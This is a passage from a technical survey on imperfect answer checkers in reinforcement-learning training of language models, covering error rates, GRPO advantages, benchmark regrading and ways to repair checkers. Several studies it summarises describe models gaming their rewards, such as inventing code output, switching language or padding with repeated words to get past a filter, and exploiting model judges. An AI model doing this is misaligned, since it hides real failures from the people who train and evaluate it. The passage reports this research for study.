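| 8 | 89.7% | 84.0% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 90.0% | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| 64 | 90.0% | 85.7% | 55.3% |

In the last column, sampling more than a few answers makes the result worse. On a question whose correct answers never pass, any accepted answer is wrong. With four samples, the checker usually rejects everything, so the procedure picks an answer at random and is right about half the time. With 64 samples, at least one wrong answer almost certainly passes, and the procedure picks it. If the checker never accepted a wrong answer, extra samples would have no effect on these questions.

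Real checkers fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers that found a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight answers to the same question. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors, and 1 would mean identical verdicts. They add that the question's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. Checkers that language models write for a single task can come close to giving identical verdicts, like the 76 out of 222 that accepted no correct solution.

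False acceptances damage selection more than equally frequent false rejections. If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers but rejects only 60% of wrong ones, four samples give a success rate of 68.4%, and more samples can't raise it above 69.2%. This is why Kang and colleagues' filter helps, although it rejects a few more correct solutions and, as they acknowledge, can't recover them. They prove that reducing false acceptances always improves the result if the false rejection rate stays the same. With the rates they measured and a model that is right 27% of the time, the same calculation gives a four-sample success rate of about 51% without the filter and 57% with it.

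### Rewards within a group of answers

Selection leaves the model as it is, whereas training changes it. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and compares their rewards. Each answer gets an advantage,

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

The training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

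Suppose the model gives eight answers, of which four are correct, and the checker rejects three of the correct ones. Only one answer gets a reward of 1, so the average is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) = 0.33.

| Answers | Advantage with a perfect checker | Advantage after three false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | +1 (four answers) | +2.65 (one answer) |
| Correct but rejected | None | −0.38 (three answers) |
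| Wrong | −1 (four answers) | −0.38 (four answers) |

(Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which changes 2.65 and −0.38 to 2.47 and −0.35.)

The three rejected correct answers get the same negative advantage as the wrong ones. The four correct answers still have a positive total advantage, 2.65 − 3 × 0.38 = 1.51, but with a perfect checker it would be 4. The model therefore still learns to answer correctly, but more weakly. It also learns to write answers like the one that passed. If that answer differed from the other three correct ones only in format, the large advantage rewards the format.

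False rejections can also produce a penalty when there is nothing to learn. If all eight answers are correct, a perfect checker gives them equal rewards, so every advantage is zero. If the checker rejects one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

If the checker rejects all the correct answers, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happened when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on 5,000 difficult questions with eight answers each. Early in training, their rule-based checker found no correct answer to about 50% of the questions, while language models that reviewed the same answers found none for 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, Qwen got no credit despite producing at least one correct answer. A rare success on such hard questions is particularly informative. By the end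 of training, the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer to 46.7% of the questions.

### How much of the signal remains

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors affect this kind of training. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever the two kinds of answer have in common, so only J is left. Dividing by the standard deviation σ then gives

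average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J/σ.

In the example of eight answers, the checker rejects three-quarters of the correct answers (ρ⁻ = 0.75) and accepts no wrong ones (ρ⁺ = 0), so J = 0.25. With σ = 0.33, the gap is 0.76, compared with 2 for a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for w, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. They describe the model by a single adjustable number z, with w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The average training step changes z in proportion to −w(1 − w) · J/σ, and a small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Combining the two gives

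dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. At J = 0 it stays where it is, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. A checker that rejects 80% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones still has J = 0.1, so in this model it will eventually teach the right behaviour. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate".

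The result rests on several assumptions:

- Whether the checker errs depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on its format or on the question.
- Averages describe the process well, which requires many answers and small training steps.
- The model sometimes produces a correct answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.
- Training can go on for as long as necessary, and nothing holds the model close to its starting point.

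Even under these assumptions, two checkers with the same J train a model at different speeds, because σ differs. Suppose J = 0.3 and 80% of the model's answers are wrong. A checker with ρ⁻ = 0.6 and ρ⁺ = 0.1 gives an advantage gap of 0.82, and swapping the two rates gives 0.63. False acceptances do more harm here because there are more wrong answers to accept. When only 20% of the answers are wrong, the first checker's gap is 0.63 and the second's is 0.82.

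False rejections especially affect the last stage of training. Without them, the share of wrong answers after t training steps eventually shrinks like 1/t², but any constant rate of false rejection slows this to 1/t. The slowdown comes from the division by σ. When nearly all answers are correct and rewarded, σ becomes small, which magnifies the penalty for a rare wrong answer. False rejections keep σ from becoming small. Rad and colleagues' estimate that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps is therefore only a rough guide.

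Gupta and Joshi tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificially corrupted verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The model scored 20.8 after training with correct verdicts. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. This order fits the calculation above, since most of the model's answers were wrong. Both scores are well below 20.8, so even if errors only slow learning, as "rate, not fate" implies, a developer whose training budget runs out before the model catches up will have a less accurate model.

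### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Most real errors don't satisfy the first assumption, because they depend on the form of the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which are easy to check exactly, and added errors to the checker's verdicts. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. The models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both started at roughly 20% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

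| Checker during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects every response that contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects every response without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
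| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The symbol `\[` opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, so the two rows that mention it represent a checker that can't handle some valid format. The models learned to avoid the rejected format and then received correct rewards again.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that false rejections, whether random or systematic, delay training but lead to similar final accuracy. The table supports this for Qwen, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, and 8.9 points lower when the checker required it to use `\[`. More training might have closed these gaps, but the experiment stopped at 500 steps.

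The rows with a random 50% error rate both have J = 0.5, so they give another comparison of the two kinds of error. False rejections hurt OLMo more than false acceptances did, but hurt Qwen less. Together with Rad and colleagues' result, this suggests that neither kind is always worse when the errors are random.

When the errors have a pattern, false acceptances are clearly more dangerous than false rejections. In the "python" run, the models learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, and they could increase their reward by doing this more often. To escape a systematic false rejection, by contrast, a model has to find a form of correct answer that passes.

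In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first nearly all correct answers were in English, and training made little progress. Then Qwen began to answer in Chinese, which the checker accepted, and its accuracy rose. OLMo instead filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to stop classifying them as English. Both models eventually got more answers right, so a measure of accuracy alone would show only a delay. But someone who asked a question in English would now get an answer in Chinese or one padded with repetition.

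This escape works only if the model sometimes produces a form the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject from the checker's rewards.

### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report the most encouraging results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and three tests per answer. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would invert every pass or fail result for all 16 answers. The scores below are the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, measured late in training with correct verdicts.

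| Groups inverted | J | Score | Difference from no errors, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 points (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 points (−13.1 to −3.8) |

A checker that is wrong on a fifth of the groups therefore seems to lower the score by less than a point, although the interval includes a loss of almost three points.

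However, inverting a whole group is an unusually mild error. It reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size, so each inverted group cancels one correct group and doesn't affect the rest of the signal. A real checker usually misjudges some answers in a group and not others, which changes their order. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for individual answers with a probability of 10%, the best score was 0.864, based on only two runs, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 without errors.

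The experiment also can't show whether false rejections or false acceptances are worse, because the main test always made both equally likely. In a further test with separate rates, swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the text, which makes more limited claims than the title, and add that they didn't test errors that persist on the same problems.

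Xu and colleagues studied natural false rejections instead. They trained each of two models twice, once with the rule-based checker alone and once with both the checker and TinyV, a small language model that rechecks every answer the checker rejects. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained with TinyV.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
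| MATH500 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC (competition problems) | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The AMC scores are consistent with a set of 83 questions, so the 1.2-point loss amounts to one question. Xu and colleagues also chose training questions on which false rejections had occurred, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary training data.

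There is also a bias in the other direction, because the rule-based checker graded the three standard test sets as well. A model trained with that checker had learned to write answers it accepts. Training with TinyV put less pressure on a model to do this, so some correct answers from the TinyV-trained model may have been marked wrong.

Gupta and Joshi summarise a similar comparison by Huang and colleagues. Sending the rule-based checker's rejections to a model judge raised the final result by 2.3 points. When a fine-tuned judge gave the rewards, the model being trained learned to exploit it, and after about 450 steps the reward no longer followed true accuracy.

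These findings are compatible, because the studies differ in conditions that matter.

The effect on training depends most on whether the errors are spread evenly over the questions. Suppose a checker rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, so that J = 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8. If the errors are random, J is 0.8 on every question and the model learns a little more slowly. But a checker can have the same overall rate if it rejects all correct answers to 15% of the questions and none to the rest. On the affected questions, J = 1 − 1 − 0.05 = −0.05. Only wrong answers earn a reward there, as in the selection example, so training on these questions reinforces wrong answers. What the model learns from the other questions may make up for this, but training for longer won't correct it.

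Wrong reference answers have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. By contrast, the survey cites a Qwen model that scored 72.0% on MATH500 when verdicts were randomly inverted for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors.

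The training method also matters. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting version. A smaller J weakens the reward's pull towards correct answers but not the penalty's pull back, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain the results of a study with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

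The wide range in that study also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the model. The survey reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were inverted, while the Qwen model tolerated 40% in the same series of experiments. J was 0.4 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, so Llama should have done better if J alone determined the outcome.

An imperfect checker is therefore good enough if its errors are close to random, J is well above zero, and the budget allows for some delay. False rejections caused by a format also do limited harm if the model can easily switch to another one. The worrying cases are questions for which the checker rejects every correct answer, and an average error rate doesn't show how many there are.

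### Scores and rankings

The factor J also describes what random errors do to a benchmark. If a model answers a share s of the questions correctly, its expected score is

s(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − s)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + J · s.

If a verifier rejects 15% of correct answers (ρ⁻) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (ρ⁺), a model that is right 60% of the time scores 53%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 61%. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, but the better model still scores higher.

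False rejections can change how models rank when the checker rejects one model's correct answers more often than another's. Suppose the checker never accepts a wrong answer. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 49% if the checker rejects 30% of its correct answers because of their format. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 57% if the checker rejects only 5% of its correct answers.

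False rejections lowered scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models run by Hugging Face. One of its six tests, MATH-Hard, contained 1,324 difficult competition problems. The examples in the prompt ended with a fixed sentence that introduced the final answer, and the original grader searched for that sentence. It missed correct answers that were put in a box instead, and it misread some of the answers it found. In February 2025 Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 submitted models with Math-Verify and described the results in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points.

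Models gained an average of 4.66 points on MATH-Hard, but the gains were uneven enough to change the top 20 completely. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. MATH-Hard is one of six tests, so an average gain of 4.66 points there adds less than one point to the overall score. Many models must therefore have had very close overall scores.

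The 4.66 points are not an exact measure of the earlier false rejections, because Math-Verify also makes errors. A test of mathematical ability should count a correct answer in a box, but whether all the earlier rejections were false is debatable. The prompt's examples showed the expected sentence, so a strict reader could treat that wording as part of the task.

When the same checker is used for training and scoring, a model's score can also rise without any improvement in its mathematics. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time before and after training, but learns to write its answers in a form the checker accepts. If the acceptance rate on correct answers rises from 85% to 100%, again with no false acceptances, the score rises from 51% to 60%. Scoring the model with a different checker, or having people read a sample of the rejected answers from before and after training, would show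 whether the gain came from better mathematics or only from formatting.

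## Repairing a checker without accepting wrong answers

A checker that always returns True never rejects a correct answer, so a drop in false rejections doesn't by itself show that a repair works. Most repairs let through at least a few more wrong answers. They also require computing time, human work or extra information about each question.

### A better sequence of tests

The outline below is for questions with an exact answer. Apart from a check on the required form, it returns True only if algebra shows the two answers are equal, and False only if their values are provably different.

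```text
check(answer, reference, question):
    a, b = both answers as exact expressions in the question's symbols
    if either fails to parse:              return UNDECIDED
    if the answer lacks a required form:   return False
    if a == b:                             return True
    if simplify(a - b) == 0:               return True
    repeat 5 times:
        x = random point where the question's conditions hold
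        v = value of a - b at x, with an error of at most e
        if v is defined and |v| > e:       return False
    return UNDECIDED
```

| Step | Fault it removes | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parsing | Mixing exact numbers with decimals | 1/2 and 0.5 |
| The question's symbols | Missing or mismatched assumptions | √(x²) and x, where x is a mass |
| Required form | Accepting an unfinished answer | 2/4 instead of lowest terms |
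| Structural match | None, but it settles easy cases quickly | |
| Zero test on the difference | Comparing simplified forms | (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 |
| Numerical test | Rounding, and points outside the domain | x/10 + x/5 and 3x/10 |
| Undecided result | Reporting failures as wrong answers | Cardano's cube roots |

A checker that recomputes the answer, like the program for 9 & 2, also has to start its calculation from exact numbers.

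Suppose the reference is √2 + √3. The wrong answer √3 − √2 differs from it by about 2.83, far more than any rounding error, so the numerical test rejects it. The correct answer √(5 + 2√6) passes if simplify reduces the difference to zero. If it doesn't, the numerical test finds no difference and the result is undecided, so the checker can then use the slower method for algebraic numbers.

The order of the tests matters less than which results each test can return. The cascade in Xin's audit accepted 10,001 for 10,000 because it returned True for any close numerical match. In the outline, a numerical match never leads to True, so some correct answers remain undecided. A developer could accept them after, say, 50 matching digits, with a small risk of accepting a wrong answer.

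The outline also needs the conditions on the variables and any required form of the answer, which most benchmarks don't store. A question that asks for a rounded value needs a stated tolerance instead of an exact comparison.

For short answers, most of the improvement would probably come from cleaning up the text better before any of these comparisons. Removing a final full stop has almost no downside, but removing too much can make a checker accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal answers that a rule-based checker may not match. A checker that deleted the units would still reject this pair, and it would accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours".

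### Accepting an answer if any checker does

Another repair is to run several checkers and accept an answer if any of them accepts it. Meta's CWM, a language model for code, uses this rule with two checkers, and the filter by Kang and colleagues uses it with four generated programs.

If n programs err independently, all of them reject a correct answer with probability (ρ⁻)ⁿ, and at least one accepts a wrong answer with probability 1 − (1 − ρ⁺)ⁿ. The table shows the effect when each program rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones.

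| Rule | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 30% | 5% |
| At least one of four accepts | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| At least two of four accept | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| At least three of four accept | 34.8% | 0.05% |
| All four accept | 76.0% | 0.0006% |

Whether 18.5% is acceptable depends on how many wrong answers there are. If 27 of 100 answers are correct, as with Llama-3.2-1B, a single program accepts about 19 correct and 4 wrong answers. If the programs' errors are independent, accepting an answer when any of four programs accepts it gives about 27 correct and 14 wrong, and requiring at least two to accept gives about 25 correct and 1 wrong. Requiring two of four therefore accepts more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than a single program does.

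Kang and colleagues still have a good reason for the more lenient rule, because their reviewing model can catch wrong solutions that the programs let through but can't restore correct ones that the programs removed.

Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, consider the opposite rule, which accepts an answer only if two checkers do. If the checkers accept wrong answers with probabilities p and q, both accept the same one with probability about pq. Their training method, MaxRL, is especially sensitive to wrong answers accepted on hard questions, because it weights a success by (N − K)/K when K of N answers pass. With eight answers, the weight is 1 if four pass but 7 if only one does. But if each checker rejects 30% of correct answers, requiring both to accept raises the false rejection rate to 51%.

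All these figures are correct only if the programs make errors independently, which is unlikely when the same model wrote them. If the model misreads a question, it may write the same mistaken condition into all four programs. Even if it understands the question, it may repeat a habit such as dividing two ordinary Python integers. Suppose that on 20% of questions all four programs reject every correct answer, and on the rest each independently rejects 12.5% of correct answers. A single program then rejects 30% of correct answers overall. Accepting an answer when any of the four programs accepts it lowers the false rejection rate to 20.0%, compared with 0.8% if the errors were independent.

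Using several different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of model judges in which the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. In the same study, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Combining checkers with different designs is more promising. In Xin's audit, accepting an answer whenever either the symbolic cascade or Math-Verify accepted it would have recovered the unreduced fractions that the cascade failed to parse but Math-Verify accepted. It would also have accepted 10,001 for 10,000, as the cascade did. Such a rule accepts every wrong answer that any of its checkers accepts, so it works best with checkers that almost never accept one.

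### Sending only the rejections to a model

A developer can avoid most of the computation a second checker would need by running it only on answers that the first one rejects. The verdicts are the same as if both had checked every answer and either could accept it, so adding the second checker can still reduce rejections of correct answers at the risk of accepting more wrong ones.

TinyV works this way. To train it, Xu and colleagues collected 638,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a proposed answer and a label. Some were real answers that their rule-based checker had rejected. For others, a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote answers with different LaTeX, numerical approximations or equivalent formulas, and language models then checked that the rewritten answers were still correct. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 of these examples,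 half of them with correct answers, to answer only True or False.

Using TinyV in training added 6% to the running time and produced the average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points described earlier. A version that wrote out its reasoning first was too slow to be practical. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. This rate matters more than TinyV's overall accuracy because TinyV checks only answers that have already been rejected.

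Huang and colleagues tested their combination of Math-Verify and a model judge on several collections. On one, DeepScaleR, roughly 7% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. A general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted half of these correct answers, and 70% of all its acceptances were right. Out of 1,000 rejected answers, it would therefore accept about 35 correct and 15 wrong ones. Those 15 would be under 2% of the wrong answers it saw. Across the collections, the combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and over 98% of its acceptances were right.

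They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with three reward systems. The table gives recall and precision for answers that Math-Verify had rejected, averaged over four collections.

| Judge for rejected answers | Recall | Precision | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.0 |
| General 1.5-billion-parameter model | 49% | 68% | 57.3 |
| The same model, trained to verify answers | 62% | 73% | 55.6 |

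The general model improved results, but training took 25.7% longer. The largest improvement was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), from 15.3 to 20.4. In general science, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers, adding a judge raised the final score by 3.6 points.

The judge trained for verification was better on both measures but gave a worse result, because the model being trained learned to exploit it. Model judges can be made to accept wrong answers, and a model trained on their rewards may learn how.

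Another verifier, xVerify, also shows that accuracy on a fixed set of answers may help little in training. Gupta and Joshi report that it is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. One likely reason is that models adapt to the checker. In the same study, models trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box it looks for, which removes many of the rejections that a better checker would have prevented. The two checkers also agree on most short answers, and false rejections often only delay learning.

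Resistance to exploitation may therefore be a better reason to choose xVerify. When Huang and colleagues used its three-billion-parameter version in training, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o's judgements would have given. The trained model scored 21.7 on AIME, at least as high as with any of their other checkers. Unlike the judges in the table, xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues recommend this type of checker when rules are not enough.

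A judge seems to need a minimum accuracy even when nobody exploits it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Correcting the training step for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a checker errs can adjust the training step instead of repairing the checker. Cai and colleagues developed two such adjustments, both for checkers whose error rate depends only on whether the answer is correct.

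The backward correction replaces the checker's reward r̃ with

(r̃ − ρ⁺)/J, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If ρ⁻ is 15% and ρ⁺ is 5%, J is 0.8, so an accepted answer gets 0.95/0.8 = 1.19 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.8 = −0.06. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But the correction requires both error rates, and when J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies random variation.

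The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate. It chooses the weights of accepted and rejected answers so that the average training step has the right direction, though not the right size. A weight of ρ⁻ for accepted answers and −(1 − ρ⁻) for rejected ones does this. With the same error rates, the weights are +0.15 and −0.85, and the averages are

- for correct answers: 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0
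- for wrong answers: 0.05 × 0.15 − 0.95 × 0.85 = −0.80

On average, the step lowers the probability of wrong answers and has no direct effect on correct ones. Correct answers still become more likely, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. This holds whatever the false acceptance rate, which changes only how strongly the step acts on wrong answers.

Both corrections only shift or rescale the rewards, so GRPO would undo them when it calculates advantages within each group. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training program therefore applies them after that calculation.

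Cai and colleagues estimate the false rejection rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the checker accepted 53 and rejected 47, including 9 that were correct. If the model marks 19% of its sample as correct, the estimate is about 9 false rejections among the 47, for a rate of 9/(53 + 9) = 14.5%. The true rate is 15%. This takes far fewer model calls than reviewing every rejection, but it doesn't identify which of the rejected answers are correct.

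Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where the checker rejected certain formats. With real checkers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate how often rewards are flipped and correct for it. With model-based rewards, and flip rates estimated from a labelled set of answers, they gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

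The forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's tests with wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates. An average rate can't describe a checker whose errors are concentrated on certain questions. If the 15% comes from questions on which the checker rejects every correct answer, correct answers to those questions get an average weight of −0.85 and wrong ones −0.80, so the correction penalizes correct answers more than wrong ones. Wrong references taken from the model's own mistakes make this worse, because the checker also accepts a wrong answer that the model often gives.

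The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong references was to verify them again. Many developers instead filter the questions. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, excluded questions from training if the starting model always or never answered them correctly. This also removes questions on which the checker rejects every correct answer, provided it doesn't accept any wrong ones. But the filter can't distinguish these from questions that are too hard.

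Training only on questions with easily checked answers also has a drawback. Xu and colleagues compared it with training on questions where false rejections had occurred. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.2% over four test sets after training on the easy-to-check questions. After training on the questions with false rejections, it averaged 51.8% with the rule-based checker alone and 54.5% with TinyV added. The two sets of questions came from different collections, so ease of checking may not explain the whole difference.

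Sampling rejected answers doesn't reveal how many wrong answers the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, in general, nothing observed during training reveals this. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so someone has to audit a sample of the accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues use such audits to adjust the training step, which makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely as long as the adjustment outweighs the reward for the errors. In tests on simple decision problems and one language model, auditing only some of the answers was enough to produce both effects.

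### Testing the checker

Many of the faults in earlier examples would have come to light if the author had run the checker on a few well-chosen answers.

| Test | What it can expose | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer that must pass | A checker that rejects everything | 75 of 222 checkers by GPT-6-Astra |
| Rewrites that keep the meaning | Faults in extraction and parsing | 1/2 followed by a full stop |
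| Changes to everything the question leaves open | Conditions the question never set | The Django repair in a different file |
| Wrong answers close to the correct one | Loose tolerances and missing conditions | 10,001 for 10,000 |

The first test takes the least work. It would have caught the program for 9 & 2, which rejects 3√3/4 however the solution reaches it. Checking each generated test against a known correct solution can also make an unreliable test writer useful. Most of the extra tests a model wrote in Rajan's study were defective, but Gupta and Joshi report that the process still repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks for a total of $3.60.

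Varying what the question leaves open is harder, because an author who has added an unjustified condition to the checker usually doesn't know it. The variations should therefore be based on the question, and preferably written by a person or model that hasn't seen the checker. For a task with tools, they would include optional arguments, the order of independent steps and harmless extra tool calls.

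Answers labelled wrong need checking too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the references were incomplete or the equality test had failed. If a test set labels such answers wrong, a checker revised to pass every test will reject those correct answers.

To estimate an error rate, the author needs a random sample of real answers as well as these deliberate cases. If a checker accepts all of n randomly chosen correct answers, its false rejection rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 correct answers, all accepted. The sample should include hard questions, since one model-based checker without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both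 error rates on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training, because the answers change as the model learns.

### Revising checkers from their errors

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this cycle of testing and revision. It starts with answers labelled correct or wrong, and a language model writes several small groups of Python functions to check them. By default, an answer passes if every function in a group returns True.

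The system then improves the groups over 20 rounds. In each round, it selects a group and gives a language model examples of that group's false acceptances and false rejections. The model identifies loopholes that let wrong answers through and conditions that are too strict. A second call to the model produces up to three revised groups, which the system tests on the same labelled answers. The selection rule favours accurate, small and little-explored groups. It can also give a bonus to groups that accept more than half of the correct answers and reject more than half of the wrong ones, so a checker that rejects everything doesn't qualify for it.

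The table shows scores before and after the search for three of the five models tested. The labelled answers came from GPT-4.1 on benchmarks for mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), tool calls (ComplexFuncBench) and following instructions (IFBench).

| Checkers written by | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
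| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 39.5 → 59.1 |
| A program that rejects everything | 38.8 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 39.5 |

The last row shows the score of a checker that rejects every answer, calculated from GPT-4.1's accuracy on each benchmark. The scores are F1 scores, apparently averaging the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the AIME questions right, so a checker that rejects everything scores 77.6 on wrong answers and 0 on correct ones, an average of 38.8. All four of Claude Haiku's initial scores match this row to within 0.1, so its first checkers probably rejected every answer, like many of those in VerifierBench. GPT-5.4's checker for ComplexFuncBench, which improved the most (55 points), also started close to this level. Showing a model its checker's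 errors seems to help most when the first attempt is nearly useless, although it did nothing for Claude Haiku on LiveCodeBench.

These scores probably overstate how well the checkers would do on new answers, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best run on the same labelled answers that guided the search. They also tried the finished checkers on answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's checkers still scored 74.8 on AIME and 78.7 on LiveCodeBench, but they fell to 49.7 on ComplexFuncBench, no better than GPT-5.4's first attempt. Because the questions were the same, even the good results don't show that the checkers work on new questions.

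The method also needs reliable labels, because if a correct answer is labeled wrong, the checker learns to make the same mistake. The functions are ordinary Python, but a language model first extracts the values they check, so an extraction error can still cause a false rejection.

When GPT-4.1 could run the best checkers on a draft before answering, its accuracy rose by 17.0 points on IFBench, 6.6 on AIME, 3.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. The search for checkers had already used labelled GPT-4.1 answers to these questions, so the gains on new questions could be smaller.
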